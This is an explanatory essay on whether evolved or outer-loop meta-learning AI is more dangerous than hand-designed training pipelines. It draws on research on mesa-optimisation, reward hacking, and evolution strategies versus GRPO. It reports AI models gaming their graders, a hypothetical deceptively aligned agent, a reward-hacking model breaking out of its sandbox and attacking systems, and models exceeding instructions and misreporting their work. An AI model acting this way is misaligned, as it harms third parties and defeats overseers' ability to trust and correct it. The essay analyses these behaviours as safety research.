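# Are evolved meta-learning systems more dangerous than hand-designed AI training pipelines?

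## The two routes and the claims made about them

Meta-learning uses one learning process to improve another. The slower process, called the outer loop, searches over learners, the rules they learn by, or the environments they learn in. It scores the results and keeps or adjusts whatever did well. The faster process, called the inner loop, is the learning a single system does during its own training or lifetime. People usually explain meta-learning through biology, where evolution shaped brains over billions of years and those brains then learn within a few decades.

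Most advanced AI comes from a different route, the hand-designed pipeline, in which engineers choose a sequence of training stages, decide what data goes into each, and run the stages in order. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) urged researchers to put far more effort into the outer-loop route, which he thought might reach general AI (AI roughly as smart as people, or smarter) first. In the same paper he judged it the more dangerous of the two, though he had reasons for going ahead. Whether he was right about the danger depends on what each route involves in practice, and the two overlap more than their names suggest.

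### A pipeline from start to finish

Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, but the Allen Institute for AI released every stage, dataset and intermediate version of its Olmo 3 family of language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In pretraining it processed about 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web pages, code and academic papers. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. Nearly everything a pipeline does to a model happens through updates like these.

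The team then did "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage on long documents so that the model could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The next three stages shaped the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated worked examples with the reasoning written out. Preference tuning used pairs of answers and raised the odds of the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems and the updates strengthened whatever earned a high score, with most scores coming from an automatic check of the answer. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its two follow-on stages took about 47 of those days.

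People chose the architecture, the data, the order of the stages and the target of each one, but training determined the values of the model's 32 billion parameters. In comparisons with evolved AI, "hand-designed" therefore describes the pipeline, not the model it produces.

People did not settle every detail of the pipeline by hand. During post-training, Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and they used optimisation methods to select the pretraining data. *Olmix* (2026) uses "swarms" of runs to decide how much of each kind of text to include in a model's training data. A sweep is already a tiny outer loop that trains several learners, scores them on a test and keeps the best one, but people write its short list of options.

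People can also leave more of the design to search. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave the whole job of post-training to an automated system, which proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. The resulting 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on held-out problems in a public reasoning contest, where the top human entry scored 0.87, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000. People had still picked the base model and the contest, so the project is hard to classify as either evolved or hand-designed. The sensible conclusion is that the two routes differ only in how much of the design is left to search.

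### What happens in an outer loop

Every outer loop trains one or more candidate learners, scores how well each one turned out, uses the scores to select or adjust the candidates, and repeats.

At Google DeepMind, for example, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) set out to learn the update rule of reinforcement learning, which determines how an agent's parameters change based on its actions and rewards. Researchers normally write this rule as equations, but the team replaced them with a second neural network, the meta-network. It began with random values, so at first its updates didn't help the agents. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, trained under this shared rule. The system then estimated their performance and calculated a "meta-gradient", the change in the meta-network that would have made the agents perform better.

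In simplified form, let θ be an agent's parameters and η those of the meta-network. The inner loop repeats θ ← θ + U(θ, experience; η), where U is the current rule's update. The outer loop repeats η ← η + β · ∂J/∂η, where J is agents' performance after training under the rule and β is a small step size. The environment's reward therefore affects the agent directly, but affects the rule only through the agents that the rule produces. Researchers discovered a rule called DiscoRL on 57 Atari games and could then use the finished rule to train new agents in quite different environments. It matched or beat the best human-written rules on several benchmarks.

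Nothing in that example evolves, because no agent reproduces and the loop doesn't discard the worst performers. The loop follows a gradient, as ordinary training does, but one level up. Clune insists that AI-generating algorithms are *not* an "evolutionary approach", because the outer loop could use gradients, Bayesian optimisation or evolution. He admits that he also had a tactical reason for making this distinction, since many of his colleagues had dismissed evolutionary methods. Researchers still don't know which method works best, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complained of a "severe lack of comparison" among the options.

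The confusion also runs the other way, since a method can be evolutionary without being meta-learning. Evolution strategies, or ES, are the main case. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, took a pretrained language model, made 30 variants of it by adding random noise to all the parameters, scored each variant on a task, and moved the model towards the noise that had scored well:

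θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the noise in variant n, Rₙ its normalised score, N the number of variants and α the step size. No variant learns anything before the test. ES searches for a better model, not a better way of learning, so it does the same job as the reinforcement learning stage in a pipeline. We can therefore infer little about meta-learning from evidence on the safety of ES, or about evolution from findings on DiscoRL.

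### Clune's three pillars

Clune called the prevailing approach the "manual path". Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and he listed dozens, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms. Someone must then combine them into a working machine, a task he compared to the Apollo programme. He proposed an alternative, an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which would learn as much as possible of this automatically and arrive at general AI by itself. He had two main reasons for thinking it could work. First, engineers in computer vision spent years refining hand-coded feature detectors, but learned ones overtook them from about 2012. Second, evolution has already produced general intelligence once, using a very simple procedure and an unfathomable amount of computation.

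The proposal has three pillars. The first is to search for neural network architectures, or wiring plans, instead of designing them by hand. The second is to learn the learning algorithms. One family of methods keeps ordinary gradient descent and searches for starting parameters that let a network learn new tasks quickly. In another, the outer loop trains a network that learns through changes in its internal activity, while its parameters stay fixed during a "lifetime". *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a forerunner of DiscoRL, compares its goal to this second pillar.

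The third pillar is to generate the environments in which the learning happens, which Clune thought was the hardest and least explored of the three. His example was POET, a system he helped build, which evolves obstacle courses alongside simulated robots that must cross them. POET copies a course that some robot has mastered, alters it slightly, and keeps the new version only if it is neither hopeless for all the robots nor too easy. Robots also move between courses, so a robot that learned its skills on one course may replace a robot that is stuck on another.

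One can generate environments with a target in mind, such as a particular skill. Clune expected more from open-ended search, which has no final objective and is supposed to keep producing new things indefinitely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who sees them in sequence and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about product T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ is harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the error, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

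An open-ended system keeps surprising its observers in ways they can afterwards understand. A television tuned to static fails this test because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels also fails, because watching past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. POET passes until its robots can cross every course that its few obstacle types (hills, gaps and stumps) allow. A language model trained on a fixed body of text fails, at least for an observer who can model that text.

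An algorithm can be open-ended without being an AI-GA, or the reverse. Clune notes that an AI-GA could aim to pass the Turing test and halt when it succeeded, and that an open-ended algorithm might produce music endlessly but never anything intelligent. He also concedes that an AI-GA would start from some human-made parts, and that real projects will mix the paths, so it will often be difficult to tell which one a group is on.

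### What people still choose

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), on which Clune was a senior author, began with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a foundation model (a large model pretrained on broad data) read, edit and run code. In each of 80 iterations, an agent analyzed its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Versions that still worked and could still edit code joined an archive of possible parents, from which high scorers with few offspring were most likely to be chosen. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%, although the foundation model stayed the same. This is a discovery loop, a cycle in which a model proposes changes, an evaluator scores them and later rounds build on the best.

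At the far end, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, filled a simulated world with more than 60,000 agents and gave them no reward. Each agent had its own small neural network of about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters. Agents that gathered enough food and water survived and made copies of themselves with slightly altered networks, and the rest died. Long foraging trips and predation emerged. Strictly speaking, there was no inner loop either, because the networks had no memory and stayed the same from birth to death, so any learning happened across generations.

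| Case | What the automated process changes | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline (Ettinger and colleagues) | The model's parameters, by gradient updates; some settings, by sweeps | Architecture, data sources, order of stages, target of each stage |
| ES fine-tuning (Qiu and colleagues) | The parameters of a pretrained model, by scoring random variants | Base model, reward, number of variants, size of the noise |
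| Learned update rule (Oh and colleagues) | The rule by which agents learn, by meta-gradient | Environments and their rewards, the framework that the rule must fit |
| Foundation-model discovery loop (Zhang and colleagues) | The agent's code: its tools and ways of working | Foundation model, benchmark, rules for the archive and for choosing parents |
| Agents evolved from scratch (Bejjani and colleagues) | The agents' networks, by mutation, survival and reproduction | Physics, resources, sensors, actions, form of the network, size of mutations |

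Every row has human choices in its right-hand column, but how directly those choices shape the finished behaviour varies. In the first two rows, people pick a target and push the model towards it, while in the last they set the rules of a small world and wait for behaviour to emerge. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives for a whole system and has only indirect influence over any one product.

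Some entries in that column can shrink, however. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The choices that remain can be hard work. AlphaEvolve is a discovery loop in which language models vary programs and an evaluator scores them. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

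### Two meanings of "more dangerous"

Clune raised three concerns about his own proposal. Designers would have less control over the values of the resulting AI. The right mix of ingredients might suddenly produce a powerful system from computing power that had achieved little before. And the AI would probably be a large system whose inner workings nobody could understand. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) raise similar concerns about open-ended systems in general, citing the loss of predictability, emergent misalignment (harmful aims that nobody put there) and the difficulty of keeping control as a system changes.

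There are three replies. First, outer loops need so much computation that this route may be slower, a drawback Clune himself acknowledges. Second, outsiders may find computation on that scale easier to notice. Third, any process that selects among variants could in principle select for safety, as breeders have selected foxes for tameness.

These arguments often address different questions because "more dangerous" has two meanings. It can refer to danger per system, which is how likely an AI from one route is to do serious harm compared with an equally capable AI from the other. It can also refer to total danger, which depends as well on how likely each route is to produce the powerful systems that people build and use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI from an outer loop would be three times as dangerous as one from a pipeline, but that the outer-loop route has only a 2% chance of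 being the one that produces those systems. The outer-loop route would then account for about 6% of the total risk, and the pipeline for the rest.

Clune's claims about values and readability concern the danger of each system. He also thought, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA path was more likely than not to reach general AI first, so he saw it as more dangerous in both senses. Someone who accepts his claims but rejects his forecast should worry about each AI-GA system while still spending most of their effort on pipelines. Hybrids complicate this comparison, because a laboratory that adds an outer loop to one stage of its pipeline may take on some of the extra danger per system even if it stays on the expected route.

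## How a designer's intentions become a system's goals

If Clune is right about values, an AI from an outer loop is less likely to have the goals its makers intended than an equally capable AI from a hand-designed pipeline. Checking this means tracing the designer's intentions through to the finished system and looking for places where they can be lost or distorted.

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of goals. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, including the usually unspoken hope that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentive is the pressure the designer builds into the algorithm, such as a score or a condition for survival. The agent incentive is what the resulting system tends to pursue. If a designer rewards a robot vacuum for collecting dirt, for instance, it might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. This is reward hacking, and it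 results from a flawed explicit incentive. The agent incentive can also be at fault. Hunger, for example, kept our ancestors fed, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

| Level | Language-model pipeline | Learned update rule | Agents evolved from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | A useful and harmless assistant | A rule that trains capable agents on new tasks | Complex behaviour, perhaps one day general intelligence |
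| Explicit incentive | Low prediction error, preferred answers, high scores on checked problems | High reward for the agents that train under the rule | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentive | Whatever the finished model tends to pursue | Whatever those agents tend to pursue | Whatever the evolved agents tend to pursue |

On every route, designers write only the middle row. They have to find out about the bottom row by examining the system.

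### Where designers can step in

Designers of a training pipeline have many chances to directly shape the model that people will use, through training text, demonstrations, ranked answers and rewards. Some laboratories also write principles and train the model to follow them. Designers can then evaluate whether the model's behaviour has changed and, if it hasn't, train it further.

Turning a designer's intentions into a system's goals is less orderly than it sounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its Alignment Science blog that after Claude 4 it clearly needed better safety training, but didn't at first know what caused the failures or which fixes would work beyond the cases it had caught. It changed its training data, environments and rewards, and reports substantially better alignment in its models since Claude Opus 4.5. One of the methods that generalised surprisingly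 well was training Claude to advise users on ethical questions.

In an outer loop, designers mainly control the selection criterion, the search space and the environments. The search space can rule some things out. Bejjani and colleagues' agents, for example, had fixed networks, so they could not form new goals during their lives. Clune suggests giving the environment generator access to the internet so that it can build tasks from real images, videos and textbook problems. He thinks the resulting AI might be more useful and understand us better.

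People can also step in while a search is running. Ecoffet and colleagues mention choosing which agents survive, changing the incentives midway and stopping an agent that is about to do harm. This takes a lot of human attention, so they propose guiding the search with a learned model of human preferences, as pipelines already do in reinforcement learning. Designers could also put an agent produced by a search through the later stages of a pipeline. These pipeline tools may work less well, however, on an agent with an unfamiliar design and no knowledge of human language.

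### The argument for less control

In a hand-designed pipeline, the explicit incentive often resembles the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces will eventually lead to the wanted result. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction without directly rewarding intelligence, and it produced human brains in one branch of life and grass in another.

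The argument that designers have less control over evolved systems is that their intentions shape the systems' goals only indirectly. Designers guess at a criterion that might lead to the kind of agent they want, and the search keeps any agent that satisfies it, by whatever means. The surviving agents then form goals as they learn during their lifetimes. Those goals depend on the agents' inherited wiring and experience, and nobody specifies them at any stage.

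Clune adds that the most effective guess might also be a nasty one. If a researcher copies the conditions of life on Earth and makes agents compete to survive, the search might favour violence, hatred, jealousy and deception because they help an agent win. The researcher might not notice that the incentives encouraged these traits. And if people believed that brutal competition was the fastest way to general AI, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

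Small systems give the warning some support. In Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s, the programmer supplied one self-copying program and let its descendants compete for computer memory. Ecoffet and colleagues recount that parasites evolved, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Predation also emerged among Bejjani and colleagues' agents. These creatures were far too simple to hate or deceive anyone in the human sense, but exploitation can clearly evolve without a designer intending it. However, a designer can choose a world that rewards cooperation, and a hand-designed pipeline that trains models against one another would carry some of the same risk.

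The argument is also weaker for outer loops that aren't open-ended. Oh and colleagues searched for a learning rule using a criterion about as direct as anything in a hand-designed pipeline, which was how well agents performed in games with known rewards. Pretraining is part of many hand-designed pipelines, yet it is rather indirect, because it trains a model to predict the next word of a web page and developers add the instruction to be helpful later. Indirectness therefore depends more on the particular incentive than on whether a project has an outer loop.

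Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that could show how serious the problem is. Researchers would specify an ideal objective exactly, then train a controller to choose the incentives of an open-ended search so that the agents it produces meet that objective. If the controller failed even in a toy world, designers with only vague goals could expect to do worse.

### Learned optimisation

Learners can form their own goals without evolution. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how this could happen in machine learning generally in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser,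 because only its designer did any searching.

Training is itself a search, through possible parameter values. If it produces a network that plans, there are two optimisers, and each has its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). They summarise its relationship to training like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

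Training searches for the parameters θ whose policy π_θ, or way of choosing actions, scores best on the training objective O_base. The learned optimiser chooses that policy because the policy scores best on the optimiser's own objective, O_mesa. In the terms used above, O_base is the explicit incentive and O_mesa is an unusually definite agent incentive. Training scores only the policy, so two systems with different goals get the same score if they behave the same way.

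Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door happens to be red. Going to the door and going to something red earn the same reward. If someone later puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the learned goal to the training objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of matching the training objective to what people want, and the term doesn't refer specifically to outer loops.

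More training doesn't automatically give a system the intended goal, because a substitute goal may be simpler or easier to pursue. A cleaning robot whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well as long as floors are the easiest source of dust. If it later finds that the soil in a potted plant is easier to collect, it may vacuum that up instead.

Whether training produces an optimiser at all, instead of a bundle of fixed habits, depends partly on how varied its tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model in which training has a total search effort of P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. It faces N environments that each need a completely different strategy. Building a learner that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and training divides the rest of its effort among the environments. The best choice of x maximises

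(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has P = 10,000 bits of optimization to use, and that building a learner that can apply x bits of its own search in each environment takes f(x) = x² of them. Training divides the rest evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, the best value of x is 5, which adds almost nothing to the roughly 1,000 bits that training applies to each environment directly. With 200 environments, the best value is 100, so training uses all 10,000 bits to build the learner and relies on the learner's own search to handle each environment.

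An environment generator is designed to make N large, so on this model open-ended systems should tend to produce learned optimisers. Outer loops that design architectures may also favour learned optimisers. Evolution builds brains through a short DNA code, and these loops may have a similar bottleneck, which favours compact, general solutions such as search. Some meta-learning research also aims to produce a network that does its own learning, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered this the closest existing work in machine learning to producing learned optimisers.

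But the same reasoning applies to hand-designed pipelines. Internet text is highly varied, and predicting what people write involves predicting how they plan, which may give a model abilities it can reuse for plans of its own. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to help models learn to plan, and today's language models can write out long chains of reasoning before they act. The theory applies to any process that searches for a learner and selects it by its behavior, whether the search uses gradient descent or evolution.

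The same is true of the most worrying case in the paper, where a learner with the wrong goal understands how training works. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid that plays five rounds, with training active only for the first two. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it heads for B immediately, training will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can reach B in the remaining three. This strategy, which they call deceptive alignment, requires a goal that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. In an evolutionary loop, the threat is elimination instead of modification, but the incentive to pretend is much the same.

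### Unintended goals in pipelines

Supporters of outer loops therefore have a strong reply to Clune. Gradient training doesn't write goals into a model either. It adjusts billions of parameters until the outputs score well, and people then have to work out what they have made. In 2019 this reply rested on theory, because Hubinger and colleagues were confident that systems at the time didn't contain dangerous learned optimisers. Real pipelines have since produced a good deal of evidence.

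OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term reward-seeking for models that pursue the training score itself. Such a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them, so its behaviour can look correct throughout training. Intermediate versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked reward hacking to wider misbehaviour. They took language models from pretraining through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using environments from the company's production training. Models that discovered how to cheat on these tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha and colleagues then studied the effect outside a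 company's production environments and released their code.

A later experiment at Anthropic was closer to a full-scale training run. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of the company's large Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat. They thought normal training might plausibly look like this at a company that hadn't worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

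The model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and also misbehaved in other ways. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had decided against such an attack on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the target appeared real and attacked anyway. It also gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed to want it. The version that Qi and colleagues started training from never made an unauthorised attack, so learning to cheat is the likely cause.

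Hacker-Opus seemed to have quite a narrow goal. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader, but it appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a harmful way to score highly. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the current task. It therefore lacked the long-term goal that deceptive alignment requires. It was still hard to catch, because ordinary behavioural tests gave little hint of a problem.

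The researchers chose environments they knew were flawed, so this was a stress test of pipelines and not a sample of their usual products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four real incidents, involving seven runs in all, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

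Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. When it recreated the situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious as the original four.

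Reward hacking is suspected of causing much of the difference between models, although no single root cause was found. In a simplified version of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, a Claude variant deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models never did.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without environments in which the task was impossible and the model could earn reward only by accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It released the version trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, researchers took a version from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of these environments. Its median score for biased reasoning fell from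 6 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model scored 4.

This result supports both sides. The pipeline's designers misjudged how a training choice would affect the model's character, as Clune's critics would predict. But they could also return to a saved version, change one part of the training and measure the difference. An outer loop can save its progress too, but after a change to its incentives, further rounds of search and learning have to run before anyone can see the effect on the agents.

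OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, but found it before release. It scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

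So choosing every stage of a pipeline by hand isn't the same as choosing the model's goals. It's harder to say how much worse an outer loop would be, because nobody has evolved an agent from scratch that is capable enough to take the same tests.

### What human data contributes

Another advantage of pipelines is that a language model is trained on trillions of words by and about people before anyone tries to make it behave well. That text includes many examples of honesty and of people's opinions of liars, so later training can strengthen a pattern the model has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a system that adopts the training objective by reference first needs some model of that objective to "point to."

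When agents evolve in a simulated world, selection acts only on differences that affect their success there. If that world contains no humans, caring about humans doesn't help an agent succeed, so selection doesn't favor it. Clune discusses the objection that such a system might be too alien to communicate with, and answers that a truly general intelligence could learn to communicate with us. That seems plausible, but the system would already have goals by the time it met people, and it could learn our language without coming to care what happens to us.

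Human data has drawbacks too. It contains plenty of deception and detailed descriptions of how companies train and test AI. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a system that forecasts technology share prices and learns about its own situation from its data on AI. Modern language models routinely get that kind of information, which makes one of the conditions for deceptive alignment easy to meet. An agent confined to a simulation would know far less about its makers, at least until they released it.

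On balance, starting from human data probably helps. Even after heavy training on tasks that rewarded cheating, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no sign of a grader, which suggests that its earlier training still shaped most of its behaviour. That training included much more than raw text, so the text can't be the whole explanation. Hand-designed pipelines also aren't the only systems with this advantage. The self-modifying coding agents of Zhang and colleagues ran on a foundation model that had learned from human data, as do other discovery loops of this kind. Agents evolved from scratch differ most from pipelines in this respect, and Clune's warning about brutal competition fits them best.

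### When outgrowing the incentive might help

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that a gap between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive, which has so far looked like a failure, may sometimes be desirable. Reason evolved because it helped people to survive and reproduce, but people have also used it to question their desires and to pursue justice, art and friendship. Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from going beyond evolution's incentive in this way. They contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips and never gives up this goal, even though it can understand how trivial the goal is.

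The human example is less encouraging than it looks, because we approve of our values only by the standard of those same values. Unlike evolution, an AI's designers would care if the system's values diverged from what they had rewarded, as ours diverged from what evolution selected for.

The example also doesn't explain why an agent that abandons one goal would move towards a better one. Ecoffet and colleagues note that intelligent agents would be more likely to reason their way to similar values if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, were correct. But philosophers disagree about it, and an agent might accept a moral truth without acting on it. The orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, also counts against this hope.

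Still, the suggestion is right about badly chosen incentives. Hacker-Opus stuck closely to what its training rewarded, and a model that cared about the purpose of its tasks would have passed up many of those rewards. Explicitly rewarding agents for surviving and multiplying is also a bad incentive, since hardly anyone would want a powerful AI to remain devoted to that. In both cases, a good outcome requires the agent to depart from the incentive, but something also has to draw it towards what people value. In a pipeline, human text and demonstrations can partly do this. In an evolved world, designers would have to do it themselves, through the environments or later training. Otherwise, an evolved agent could stop caring about reproduction and adopt another goal that people don't value, such as making paperclips.

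## What experiments show about gradient updates and selection among variants

Researchers can't yet test a capable evolved agent against a language model, but they can compare two ways of training the same model. Several groups have trained one copy of a pretrained model with a gradient method, GRPO, and another with evolution strategies (ES), which select among random variants. They used the same reward for both copies and looked at what else changed. The results help show whether selection is more likely than gradient training to reward cheating or cause unintended changes, which is a narrow part of the larger question.

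### How each method changes a model

Training pipelines commonly use GRPO for their reinforcement learning stage. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, picking each token partly at random so that the answers differ. After a scorer grades the answers, the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then uses a gradient update to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, while limiting how far a single update can shift these probabilities.

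ES varies the model instead of its answers. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, follow the version that Qiu and colleagues developed for language models. One iteration has five steps:

1. Draw N random noise vectors εᵢ, each with one number for every parameter in the model.
2. Make N variants of the current model θₜ by adding noise to it. Variant i has parameters θₜ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise.
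3. Let every variant answer the training prompts, and record its reward Rᵢ.
4. Turn the rewards into standard scores: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

Each update therefore moves the model towards variants that scored above average and away from those that scored below, while a variant with exactly the average score has no effect. The algorithm then discards all the variants and starts again from the updated model. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 variants, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks.

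To see how far training has changed a model's behaviour, researchers use a quantity called KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ base) = average of log[p_new(y) / p_base(y)]

Here y is an answer, p_new and p_base are the probabilities that the trained and original models give it, and the average is over answers drawn from the trained model. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. Suppose the original model answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often, and the trained one answers "yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

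KL divergence measures how much a model's behaviour has changed, not whether the change is good. The result depends on the prompts, since a model can behave as before on history questions and very differently on arithmetic. Many versions of GRPO subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

### Reward hacking in a test of short answers

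The best evidence in favour of ES comes from an experiment that Qiu and colleagues ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it to answer more briefly, using only two prompts: the sum 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly. The reward was based on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, and didn't depend on whether the answer was right. For the sum, any single character would have earned the same maximum reward as the correct answer, "8".

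Some of the GRPO models exploited this by sometimes producing short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was zero or only 0.01. Qiu and colleagues did not see this behavior under ES, which had no KL penalty and earned similar rewards. These findings remain in the latest version of the paper, from February 2026.

The test used eight new questions, such as the capital of France, and four random seeds per setting. The best ES setting had an average reward of 0.919 (out of 1) and a KL divergence of 0.81. The best GRPO setting that avoided cheating, with a penalty of 0.0167, had a reward of 0.911 and a KL divergence of 1.59. ES got a similar reward with about half the change in behaviour, and its rewards varied much less between seeds.

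Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES looks for a good neighbourhood of models, while GRPO looks for a single good model. In effect, ES maximises

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε)

over random noise ε. If a cheat works only at one precise setting of the parameters, most of the nearby variants score badly and the average stays low. They also point out that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives a model many chances to stumble on a symbol that happens to score well. During ES training, each variant always picks its most likely token, so it can't stumble on a symbol in this way.

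This explanation of why the two methods behave so differently is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues still lack direct evidence for it. Averaging over nearby parameters should also protect only against cheats that stop working when the parameters change slightly. A general habit of looking for the answer key would probably survive such changes, and ES would then reinforce it much as GRPO does. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus seems to have learned habits of this more robust kind.

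The experiment is also very small, and a slightly stronger penalty was enough to stop GRPO models from cheating. But developers have to find the right strength, which Qiu and colleagues expect to differ between problems, so not needing to tune a penalty would be an advantage for ES. Qiu and colleagues also claim in their impact statement that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. They didn't test this, and later experiments give some reason to doubt it.

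### What models forget

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that ES damages abilities the reward doesn't cover. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). During training, they also tested the model on HellaSwag, which measures commonsense reasoning.

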